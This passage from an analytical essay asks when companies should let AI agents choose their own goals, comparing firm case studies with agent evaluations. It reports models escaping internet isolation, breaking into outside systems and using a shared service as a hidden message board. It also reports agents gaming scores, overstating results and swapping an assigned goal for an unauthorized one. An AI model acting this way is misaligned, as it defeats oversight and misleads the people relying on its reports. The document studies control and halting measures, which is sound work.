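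Shared values also conflict with independent scrutiny, more sharply for agents than for people. A firm wants colleagues to agree about what matters but not to make the same mistakes. Buurtzorg's nurses have similar training, but they differ in age, experience and temperament. Copies of one model differ mainly in their prompts and in what they have read so far. If a company replaces a copy that repeatedly approves bad plans with another copy of the same model, the replacement is likely to approve similar plans.

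The parcel company would probably do best to let worker agents share a model and have someone or something less similar review their work, such as an employee or a model from another developer. The reviewer should see the whole plan and the owners' original instruction, not just a coordinator's summary, and the workers should not be able to leave the reviewer off their messages. The company should also test the whole team together, since testing each agent alone would not have revealed the gap that Shen and colleagues found.

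With more scrutiny, reviewers also reject more good work. If three independent reviewers each object to 10% of sound plans, and any of them can stop a plan, the team will hold up about 27% of its sound plans. That rate may be acceptable when the depot is choosing a goal it will keep for a year, but not for every change to a delivery route.

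## Central approval, intervention and the return to hierarchy

When colleagues approve a harmful plan or block a sound one, someone outside the group may have to overrule them. Firms that give staff a lot of freedom usually reserve this power for central management, and some have used it so often that the freedom meant little. The best-documented case is Oticon, the Danish hearing-aid maker that let its staff choose their projects.

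### Oticon's project committee

Oticon's share of the world market fell from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987. *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) describes what the company did next, drawing mainly on earlier studies and press reports but also on interviews with its former chief executive, Lars Kolind, and its head of personnel. Kolind took over in 1988. At first he approved almost every expense himself and laid off many employees. When he ran out of costs to cut, he decentralized. In August 1991 Oticon moved its head office to a new building without departments or private offices, and the staff there began choosing their own work.

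Anyone could propose a project, and a committee of Kolind and three other managers approved or rejected it using only two formal criteria. The project had to fit Oticon's business, and it had to earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%. At that rate, 130 kroner next year is worth 100 kroner today.

Suppose a project costs 1 million kroner at the start and then brings in 500,000 kroner a year for three years. Its income is worth

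500,000/1.3 + 500,000/1.3² + 500,000/1.3³ ≈ 908,000 kroner

so the committee would reject it, even though it brings in 1.5 million in total. To pass, it would have to bring in about 551,000 a year. Any income after the third year counts for nothing. Oticon's staff could therefore choose their own goals, provided that these paid off quickly.

The leader of an approved project advertised it on an electronic bulletin board, recruited people from other projects and negotiated their pay. The committee reviewed the project's progress every three months. This arrangement looks like the division of rights that Fama and Jensen recommended, in which staff propose and carry out projects while someone else approves and monitors them.

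But the committee didn't monitor how much staff time the projects needed in total. It kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest of about 70 running projects. Even if every project passed the committee's test, together they could need more people than Oticon had. In practice, employees joined more projects than they had time for, and project leaders lured away each other's staff.

The committee also frequently stopped projects it had approved, or changed who worked on them. Sometimes new technology had made a project unnecessary, or the idea had been bad from the start. The committee published no general plan because it would have had to revise it constantly, so staff could not predict which projects would survive. At a 1995 company meeting called "Take shots at top management!", Oticon employees complained that managers interrupted projects for no clear reason and that the company was far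 better at starting projects than at finishing them.

The next year Oticon put its projects under three business teams, each with two leaders. A new centre with nine managers took charge of all projects and their funding, and appointed the project leaders. Senior executives now proposed most projects, although staff could still suggest ideas. The company also shut down the electronic job market.

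The new centre intervened less than the old committee had. It examined ideas more carefully before approving them, and its stated policy was to stick with approved projects. Oticon's staff therefore lost much of their goal-setting autonomy but could be more confident of finishing what they started.

### Oticon's profits before and after 1996

Oticon's profit margin rose under the free structure and stayed high after the company abandoned it.

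| Year | Structure | Revenue (million kroner) | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Kolind approves nearly all spending | 450 | 8.0% |
| 1991 | Free choice of projects begins in August | 477 | 1.8% |
| 1994 | Free choice of projects | 750 | 17.9% |
| 1995 | Free choice, with staff protest | 940 | 12.4% |
| 1996 | Recentralization begins | 1,087 | 12.8% |
| 1999 | Business teams and central project management | 1,884 | 17.9% |

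The free structure probably explains only part of Oticon's early rise. Insiders say the MultiFocus hearing aid saved the company, but it came out in 1991, so most of its development must have taken place before the reorganization. Still, Foss reports that the new structure revived projects the old management had shelved, and that Oticon halved its product development time.

Profit fell from about 134 million kroner to 117 million in 1995, although sales grew by a quarter. This fall may not be the reason for the retreat, since a single bad year could have many causes and the margin was still far higher than in 1991.

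The good results after 1996 don't prove that the hierarchy was better either. That year Oticon launched DigiFocus, the first fully digital hearing aid, which it had developed under the free structure. Most of the company's new products in the following years were based on DigiFocus. Foss suggests that the free structure may have been worth adopting even though it could not last, because it shook up a bureaucratic company and produced inventions that a more orderly one could then sell.

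### Why the centre can't promise to stay out

Foss blames the retreat mainly on selective intervention, in which the centre overrides some delegated decisions after promising to leave them alone. The economist Oliver Williamson introduced the idea by asking why every industry isn't a single giant firm. A large firm could treat its units like independent companies and step in only when this would bring a net gain, so it should do at least as well as a collection of small firms, and sometimes better.

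Williamson answers that the units can't rely on such a promise, because the centre may also step in for bad reasons and no court will enforce a boss's promise to leave a subordinate alone. The owner of an independent company has a legal right to make its decisions, but an employee's decision rights are "loaned, not owned", a phrase Foss takes from the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy.

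According to Baker and his co-authors, a manager may still keep her promise if she cares enough about her reputation. Suppose depot staff look harder for good projects when they trust head office, and this extra effort is worth $100,000 a year to the parcel company after subtracting the cost of the bad projects that head office lets through. This year head office can see that one project is bad, and cancelling it would save $300,000. If it cancels, the staff will feel betrayed and stop making the extra effort from next year. The table shows what that lost effort is worth today.

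| How long staff withhold the extra effort | Discount rate of 10% | Discount rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $174,000 | $136,000 |
| Forever | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |

Head office should let the bad project continue if the staff would never forgive a cancellation, but cancel it if they would forgive after two years. Forgiving staff are more likely to be overridden because overriding them costs less. A head office that cares little about the future will cancel in either case, since at a discount rate of 40% even a permanent loss of trust costs only $250,000.

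This example assumes that staff work harder only because they expect to gain from the results. Foss also draws on psychological research suggesting that arbitrary interference damages people's commitment even when they earn a flat wage. Overconfident managers make the problem worse, because they override good decisions as well as bad ones.

Foss describes two ways for managers to make their promise more believable. They can avoid learning much about individual projects, since a manager who can't tell which ones are bad has little reason to cancel any. They can also give themselves something to lose by breaking the promise, for instance by announcing a policy of not interfering or by investing their own money in the company. Kolind had put about 25 million kroner into Oticon and intervened anyway. He seems to have believed that he and the committee often knew better than the project teams.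 If so, his investment gave him even more reason to intervene.

Foss argues that removing layers of management can make interference more likely, because the chief executive then knows enough about every project to have an opinion about it. In a tall hierarchy, he would know less about each project, and cancelling one could mean overruling several managers. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that subordinates have more real authority when their superiors are overloaded.

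### Other explanations for Oticon's retreat

Foss considers several other explanations. Oticon had no career ladder to motivate people, but it had introduced performance pay. Employees worked outside their specialities, but this could be useful, for example when an engineer learned to write good English and could translate technical documents himself. Some project groups kept knowledge to themselves because they were competing for resources, and some lobbied the committee for high priority. Foss thinks these problems were real but too small to explain the retreat on their own, though together they may have been costly.

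He takes the untracked staff time more seriously but argues that Oticon could have solved this problem without reorganizing, by limiting each employee to two projects that together filled no more than a working week. He also notes that Kolind was increasingly busy with companies Oticon had acquired, and that Kolind's leadership may have held the free structure together.

The shortage of staff time may matter more than Foss allows. If 70 projects compete for too few people, somebody has to decide which projects get staff. The committee hadn't decided this when it approved the projects, so it had to do so later by stopping projects or moving people. A limit on the total work approved might have prevented many of the interventions that staff resented. Since Oticon both controlled its projects more tightly and promised to stop interfering, its experience doesn't show which change helped more.

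Foss's explanation is plausible, but it rests on one company and on accounts that others wrote for other purposes. The abstract of the published version of *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* is suitably cautious, with its claim that managerial meddling "arguably caused" the change. Zappos also brought back managers, but it didn't explain why in enough detail to settle the question.

### An autonomous division at Wells Fargo

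The centre can also intervene too little. At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank fired about 5,300 people for violating its sales rules. After an investigation in which a law firm conducted 100 interviews, the bank's independent directors concluded in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that the bank had given the leaders of its branch-banking division too much autonomy.

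The bank's managers had a saying, "run it like you own it". Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her senior colleagues set sales targets so high that they expected only about half the regions to meet them. But branch staff had little freedom. The division passed its targets down to every branch and ranked the results, and in some areas managers called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. The case therefore shows what can happen when the head of a unit chooses a harmful goal and also has power over the people who should object to it. It is not evidence about letting front-line workers choose their goals.

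The division's risk managers reported mainly to the division itself. The bank's chief risk officer relied on one of them for information and could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt to change course. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the division had taken over much of the monitoring of its own decisions. In May 2015 managers told a board committee about 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the division-wide total. The division had dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014 alone.

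Even staff outside the division missed the pattern, because they handled each complaint or lawsuit separately. The personnel department had records of many cases but no system for combining them. Each complaint alone seemed to be about one dishonest employee, but repeated complaints from different branches might have shown that the targets were the problem.

In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its business units to the central risk department and abolished sales targets in its branches. Conditions had started to improve before then. If a customer never puts money in a new account, the account may be unwanted. The share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then began to rise in 2013 and passed 95% by 2016. From 2013 the division raised its targets more slowly and central staff paid more attention to sales abuses,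 so we can't separate the effects of these two changes using these figures.

The directors concluded that only abandoning the sales targets could fully solve the problem. Requiring central approval earlier might not have helped much, because the bank's chief executive, John Stumpf, championed both the sales culture and decentralization and could have approved the same targets himself.

The directors also acknowledged that their own board should have centralized risk control sooner, demanded more concrete plans from managers and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. But Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors had failed to get at the root causes of the scandal.

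### Bayer's 90-day cycles

Some large companies are still moving toward decentralization. Bill Anderson, who became chief executive of the German drug and farm-chemicals company Bayer in 2023, introduced a system in which teams plan their work in 90-day cycles. He expected Bayer to have 5,000 to 6,000 such teams. Bayer also removed layers of management, and by August 2025 had cut about 12,000 jobs from a workforce of roughly 100,000. Bayer reported that the changes saved about €500 million in 2024, and it aimed to save €2 billion a year by 2026.

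The savings are weak evidence that self-managing teams work better, because cutting jobs saves money under any structure. If each of the 12,000 jobs had cost €100,000 a year, Bayer would save €1.2 billion even if the remaining employees worked as before. Bayer's loss of about €2.6 billion in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the company was dealing with lawsuits over its weedkiller Roundup, weak prices for farm chemicals and the loss of patent protection for Xarelto, its best-selling drug. Better evidence would come from comparing teams that adopted the system early with similar teams that adopted it later, and from counting how often managers overrode the teams' plans.

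A fixed cycle could, however, reduce the problem that Foss describes. If a company promises to leave a team alone for 90 days, the team knows how long its authority will last, and the company can choose a different goal for the next cycle without breaking its promise. But the company still has to resist intervening during the cycle, even if it knows by day 40 that the project is a mistake.

### What changes when the centre overrides an agent

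An AI agent may search for projects just as thoroughly after someone overrules it. If so, the parcel company would avoid the loss of $100,000 a year in effort that it had with the depot staff, so it should cancel the bad project and save $300,000. It also wouldn't need to promise not to overrule the agent, and could let it choose goals for one week and withdraw the permission the next.

Such reversible grants of authority should therefore cause fewer problems with agents than with people. This prediction is based on how agents work rather than on experiments, and it may not hold for every agent. An agent that keeps a record of its rejected proposals might start to suggest only small, safe goals. The company could test this by giving the same agent the same task with and without that record. If the record does limit the agent to such goals, the company can remove the rejections that no longer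 matter, which it can't do with an employee's memory.

People may still be discouraged when the company overrides an agent. Suppose depot workers have changed their shifts to suit a goal the agent chose, and head office cancels it a week later. If this happens repeatedly, the workers may stop cooperating with new goals. An engineer who has spent months preparing an agent's task could react the same way.

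Cancelling also wastes work. Suppose an agent chooses to redesign the company's packaging, which would cost $8,000 and save $10,000. A manager would have preferred a project to fix wrong addresses, which would cost $6,000 and save $12,000, but the company can afford only one.

| When the manager reviews the choice | Gain from finishing the packaging | Gain from switching to addresses |
|---|---|---|
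| Before any work | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| After the agent has spent $6,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

Each figure counts only the costs and savings still to come. Before any work starts, the manager should choose the address project. After the agent has spent $6,000, she should let it finish the packaging, although this leaves the company $4,000 worse off than if she had reviewed the goal early. A fast agent can reach this point before anyone has looked at its goal. Being able to cancel at any time is therefore a poor substitute for advance approval, at least when the work is expensive.

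Approving goals in advance takes managers' time, which limits how many agents can choose goals at once. Oticon's experience suggests that managers should also check the total resources the proposed goals require. If the agents at ten depots each propose a goal that needs two of the company's four engineers, each proposal may look reasonable on its own, but the company can support only two of the ten.

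Managers should also compare decisions across agents, to avoid the mistake that Wells Fargo's control staff made. A single refused refund may be justified, but if agents at every depot start refusing refunds in the same week, they may share a bad instruction. A reviewer who sees one refund at a time would not notice this.

### Halting agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows what central intervention can involve. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also used a shared internal service as a message board, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

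OpenAI then took back some of the freedom it had given its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of runs with its upcoming model Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", effects that had nothing to do with the models' motivation.

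OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains how the company now controls a model from training to public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its release to the public. During research, when OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

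OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that is part of this system. Once staff decide to stop a research job, the switch halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It works on the computers that run the model, so it can stop a program even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. OpenAI's staff can stop a job without the cooperation of the team running it, whereas Wells Fargo's chief risk officer had to persuade the division to act.

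The human decision can take much longer than 35 seconds. On September 20, an agent working on a search task during training found a gap in the network's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Even so, 日本時事新聞 reports that it took 2.5 hours to stop the work, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference. In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts, after which staff should pause the activity unless they were certain that the alert was false. Stopping work when staff are unsure limits the damage from slow decisions but also interrupts more harmless work.

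After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Monitoring is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company that spends $50,000 a month running its agents might spend another $10,000 monitoring them.

OpenAI's agents were working on tasks assigned by others, so these events are evidence about stopping an agent, not about approving its goals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers a closer parallel to Oticon's committee. It argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, so whoever wants to continue the run has to make the case for it. But these documents come from OpenAI itself, and they do not show how often its reviewers would approve something they should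 have stopped.

OpenAI's switch stops the models' output if the switch itself breaks down. The parcel company could apply the same principle by making an agent's authority to pursue a goal expire after a week unless a manager renewed it. If the manager forgot, the agent would stop, whereas Wells Fargo's division carried on when nobody at the centre looked closely.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. An agent that places one order a second could place 35 more before a switch like OpenAI's took effect, and thousands more while staff decided whether to use it. A company using the agent could hold orders briefly before sending them, so that a halt would still stop them. For a contract the company can't cancel, the hold would have to last as long as its staff need to decide.

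## What AI agents do when the choice of goal is theirs

How often a company has to halt its agents depends partly on how well they choose goals. An agent has to be able to reach a goal, judge which goal is worth pursuing, and keep to that goal over a long task. The parcel company's agent might be very good at preventing breakages, yet choose that goal when customers care more about late parcels. Or it might start out trying to prevent breakages and end up trying to save fuel instead.

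Most direct tests of these abilities use AI research tasks, because developers want to know how much of their own work agents could take over. Agents that choose research projects well could still choose poor goals for a depot.

### Reaching a goal that people have measured

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Before its next attempt, it could read what the other agents had tried.

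The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, it used the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score, a share of 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across tests. With two tests, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, while shares of 0.9 and 0 give 0, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one test. A separate evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

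For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

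Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which must have been lucky. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods with few resources than that they have better ideas.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the choice of goals. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents could evidently find a promising approach without help. But people had chosen the faults and built the tests, and that work mattered, because the agents' gains did not generalize when they had only one test on which to improve.

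A clear measure also gave the agents a score they could game. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

### Judging which proposal is better

Choosing between research proposals is closer to choosing a goal, because nobody has results yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. A model wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

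Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with an average of 46 for coin tosses. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank models reliably. Almost all of them scored within the range that chance could explain.

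In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The results give no sign that judgement is improving, but the test had too few pairs to show that it is getting worse.

Several features of the test make the gap hard to interpret. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to people who had discussed a proposal and were confident about it. The models did not discuss the proposals. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right.

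Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose two proposals addressed different questions. This matters for goal-setting because a depot choosing between breakages and late parcels is comparing two problems rather than two solutions to one problem. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

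A company that tells an agent to be stricter may not improve its judgement much. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had rated for soundness. Twelve models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. A stricter prompt made them less willing to approve proposals, including good ones, without making them much better at telling good from bad.

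### Working on an open question

What an agent does when its first idea fails can also show its judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had agents invent a training method for language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method, invented by human researchers, that neither model had seen.

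Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for time, because its method slowed training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 already had the human method and still did not fully match its results. Part of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out an idea, so the test can't separate poor choices of what to try from poor execution.

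In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how agents choose badly. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model calls. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

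The agents started well. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had begun with, and they ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours. The other had to build a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. It ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, though it had more than 100 hours left.

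That second agent then changed its goal from building a detector to showing that detectors don't work, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its instructions required a paper and gave it no option to stop, which may have encouraged the change, but nobody had authorized it. In a business, the equivalent would be an agent that fails to reduce breakages and reports that they can't be reduced.

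The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not return to their original course. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, and the graders' complaints were specific enough for others to check.

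These four studies left different choices to the agent, and none left it the choice of the overall goal.

| Study | What people fixed | What the agent chose | What it can show about choosing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The fault and its tests | The training method | Whether agents need a person to suggest a direction |
| Baig and colleagues | The proposals | The better of two | Whether a model shares experts' preferences |
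| Owen and Bye | The score to improve | The idea and the experiments | Whether agents recognize that an idea isn't working |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question | Hypotheses, evidence and when to stop | Whether agents set good sub-goals and revise them |

### Keeping to a goal over time

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Measuring it requires a task in which every decision serves either the original goal or a competing one. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a simulation in which an agent buys and sells shares. The instructions state one goal, and the simulation then pushes the agent toward another. The experimenters group the shares by which goal they fit. In one example, a solar company fits the agent's goal and an oil company fits the competing one.

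They score drift in two ways. An agent drifts through action if it buys shares from the wrong group, or saves its money when it should buy from the right one. It drifts through inaction if it keeps shares it bought for a temporary goal after that goal has ended. Suppose the parcel company tells an agent to reduce breakages but to spend two weeks of December clearing a backlog. If the agent rushes packing to clear the backlog and leaves the rushed schedule in place in January, it has drifted through inaction. A manager who reviews only the agent's new decisions would miss this.

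All the models in the 2025 experiments drifted from their goals to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with the models' tendency to repeat earlier patterns, which grew stronger as the text they were reading got longer.

Agents now work for much longer, and Kirgis and colleagues' logs from 2026 show a less dramatic kind of drift. Their agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them. Both final papers exceeded the page limit. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one used its credit. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions when the software condensed their earlier work to make room for more. A fault in that software also forced fourteen restarts in one run and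 five in the other. These observations come from a few long projects, not a controlled measurement, and they show agents forgetting limits more often than adopting a new aim.

Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt in a fresh session, where they reread the briefing and a file of what they had already tried. This should reduce such forgetting, but the study did not test the agents without it, so how much it helped is unknown. Rereading is unlikely to be enough for every task. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the software made the agent reread its instructions at every turn, but the agent still spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

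### When people let agents pick their own aims

Some experiments have left more of the choice to the agent. In one of the earliest, *Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and co-authors, GPT-4 played the game Minecraft and repeatedly chose its own next task, such as making a better pickaxe. When the experimenters replaced its choices with random ones, the agent found 93% fewer kinds of item. It also did worse with a sequence of tasks designed by people, because the sequence couldn't adapt to what the agent was carrying or where it was. This is evidence that a model can choose useful sub-goals. But the prompt gave it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, and a Minecraft player finds out within minutes whether a task was worth doing.

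In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave agents a lasting memory and no task, and ran six models three times each. In some runs, the agent planned and carried out projects over many cycles. In others, it investigated its own thinking or wrote about its own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, so the choice seems to come largely from a model's training. The set-up may have contributed too, since an agent with little to look at except its own memory will probably write about itself. In the same year, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with few instructions, and nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness.

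In the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, several agents share a group chat and each has its own computer. Their first assignment, in 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. They chose Helen Keller International, which works against blindness and malnutrition, and raised about $2,000 for it and a second charity. The agents picked a respectable cause and followed through, but people had given them the goal of raising money. A later Village project to train a model went less well, and Kirgis and colleagues cite poor choice of data as a main reason.

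In simulated societies, a goal written into one agent's prompt can influence what other agents do. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and co-authors put 25 agents in a small virtual town and wrote into one agent's description that it intended to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited others, who passed on the news, and five of the twelve invited agents came. Four of the other seven had said they were interested but made no plan to attend. The researchers supplied the idea for the party, although an observer might have thought the agents had come up with it themselves.

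These experiments used different models and counted success differently, so their results can't be combined into an overall rate at which agents finish what they choose. The agents also had no owner whose wider intent they could violate. Those that started their own businesses could at least be judged by profit, but the test was too short to show whether they had chosen well.

A company can measure how much its prompt influences an agent's choice of goal by running the agent several times on the same records with differently worded instructions. Suppose the agent chooses to work on breakages in nine of ten runs when the prompt mentions "quality", and on late parcels in eight of ten when it mentions "service". The choice would then depend more on the prompt's wording than on conditions at the depot.

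### Whether poor judgement will last

The best evidence that newer models are improving comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026). To separate judgement from programming, they had the tested model only design experiments and interpret the results, while another agent wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of eight research tasks. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

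Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, measured against the experts and ignoring computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The recent acceleration is therefore more in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good the result is.

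Owen and Bye, too, call progress "exceptionally fast", despite the poor results in their own test. Import AI (2026) reports that a startup, Inherent, has trained a small model to supervise larger ones, hoping it will develop taste in research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This figure doesn't measure how good the decisions are. If people make five of every hundred decisions, and one of those five is what kind of model to build, they still set the goal.

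The evidence for a more lasting limit comes from tests with less feedback. The rerun of TASTE found no progress in newer models, even though they are far better than their predecessors at other work. When the company Prime Intellect had several recent models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the models chose very different experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one writer's view of one model, though he reports that most feedback on the model was negative.

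Judgement of goals may also improve more slowly than other abilities. Developers can train a model on tasks whose results they can check, such as a fixed research problem with a score. They could use experts' preferences to train it to choose the problem itself, but the experts in TASTE barely agreed with each other before they talked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on tasks that are hard to supervise, an agent's work may look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Training on such work could teach a model to choose goals that merely sound good.

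This limit may not be permanent. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that it is already disappearing within a fixed problem, and Fable 5's score on proposals for different questions suggests that models also have some judgement about which problem to choose. The tests of that judgement are too small to show how fast it is improving.

Much depends on how soon a company learns whether a goal was good. Chen and colleagues' agents could draw on about 150 scored attempts within two days. If the parcel company has ten depots and each tries one new goal per quarter, it would get 40 results a year and need almost four years to reach 150. It would learn faster about breakages, which a depot can count every week, than about customers' trust, which may take years to change.

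## Deciding which goals to hand to agents: a worked example

A company can't wait years for results before deciding which goals its agents may set, so it has to start with rough estimates and correct them later. This example uses an invented online retailer and illustrative figures. The retailer has 12 AI agents, one for each sales region. Each agent could set delivery-time targets, choose promotions and decide how generous refunds should be. It can also create temporary agents to do parts of the work.

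In the simple model of delegation, an agent should make the decision if b² + s is less than v. Suppose v is 36 and b is 4 for both deliveries and promotions. Head office then typically misses the best delivery target by about six minutes and the best discount by about six percentage points. The agents set delivery targets four minutes too fast and discounts four percentage points too large.

| Goal | Squared bias (b²) | Spillover (s) | Loss if the agent decides | Loss if head office decides | Who decides |
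|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-route targets | 16 | 2 | 18 | 36 | Agent |
| Promotion targets | 16 | 25 | 41 | 36 | Agent proposes, a person ratifies |

The goals differ only in their spillovers. Faster routes in one region barely affect the others, but a deep discount in one region can delay orders everywhere because all regions share a warehouse. The agents should still propose promotions, because they have read the local sales records and a v of 36 applies only if head office has seen what they report.

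### A legal limit on refunds

Suppose the law gives customers 14 days to return goods, and the owners would do best with a 16-day window. An agent that puts too much weight on costs sets 12 days. With no spillover, its loss is 4² = 16, well below 36, so under the model, the owners should let the agent decide. But the retailer would break the law whenever it turned away a customer on day 13. The model doesn't account for this because it assigns the same loss to 12 days and 20 days.

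Adding the expected fine doesn't solve the problem. If a breach costs 1,000 and one policy in a hundred breaks the law, the expected loss rises by 10, from 16 to 26, which is still below 36. The retailer would then be treating lawbreaking as an acceptable business expense. If it adopted 100 such policies, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63%, and the other agents' lawful policies would not cancel that breach out.

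A legal limit should instead remove options before anyone compares losses. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines what an agent may do as the overlap between the limits set by every party with a binding say, so any one party can rule out an action. At the retailer, software would reject any window under 14 days, whoever proposed it. Head office needs this limit too, because if it misses by six days, it could set a 10-day window. The agent that would have set 12 days now has to set 14, and its loss falls from 16 to 4.

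Software can't check every legal duty so easily. Deciding whether a product is faulty, for example, may take judgement. The retailer therefore has a person approve its refund policy, while the agents handle individual cases.

### What each grant contains

The retailer can write the whole arrangement down before the agents start.

| | Delivery-route targets | Promotion targets | Refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
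| Initiation | Regional agent | Regional agent | Regional agents or staff |
| Ratification | Regional agent, within the limits below | Finance manager | Head of customer service, with a lawyer |
| Implementation | Regional agent | Regional agent | Regional agents |
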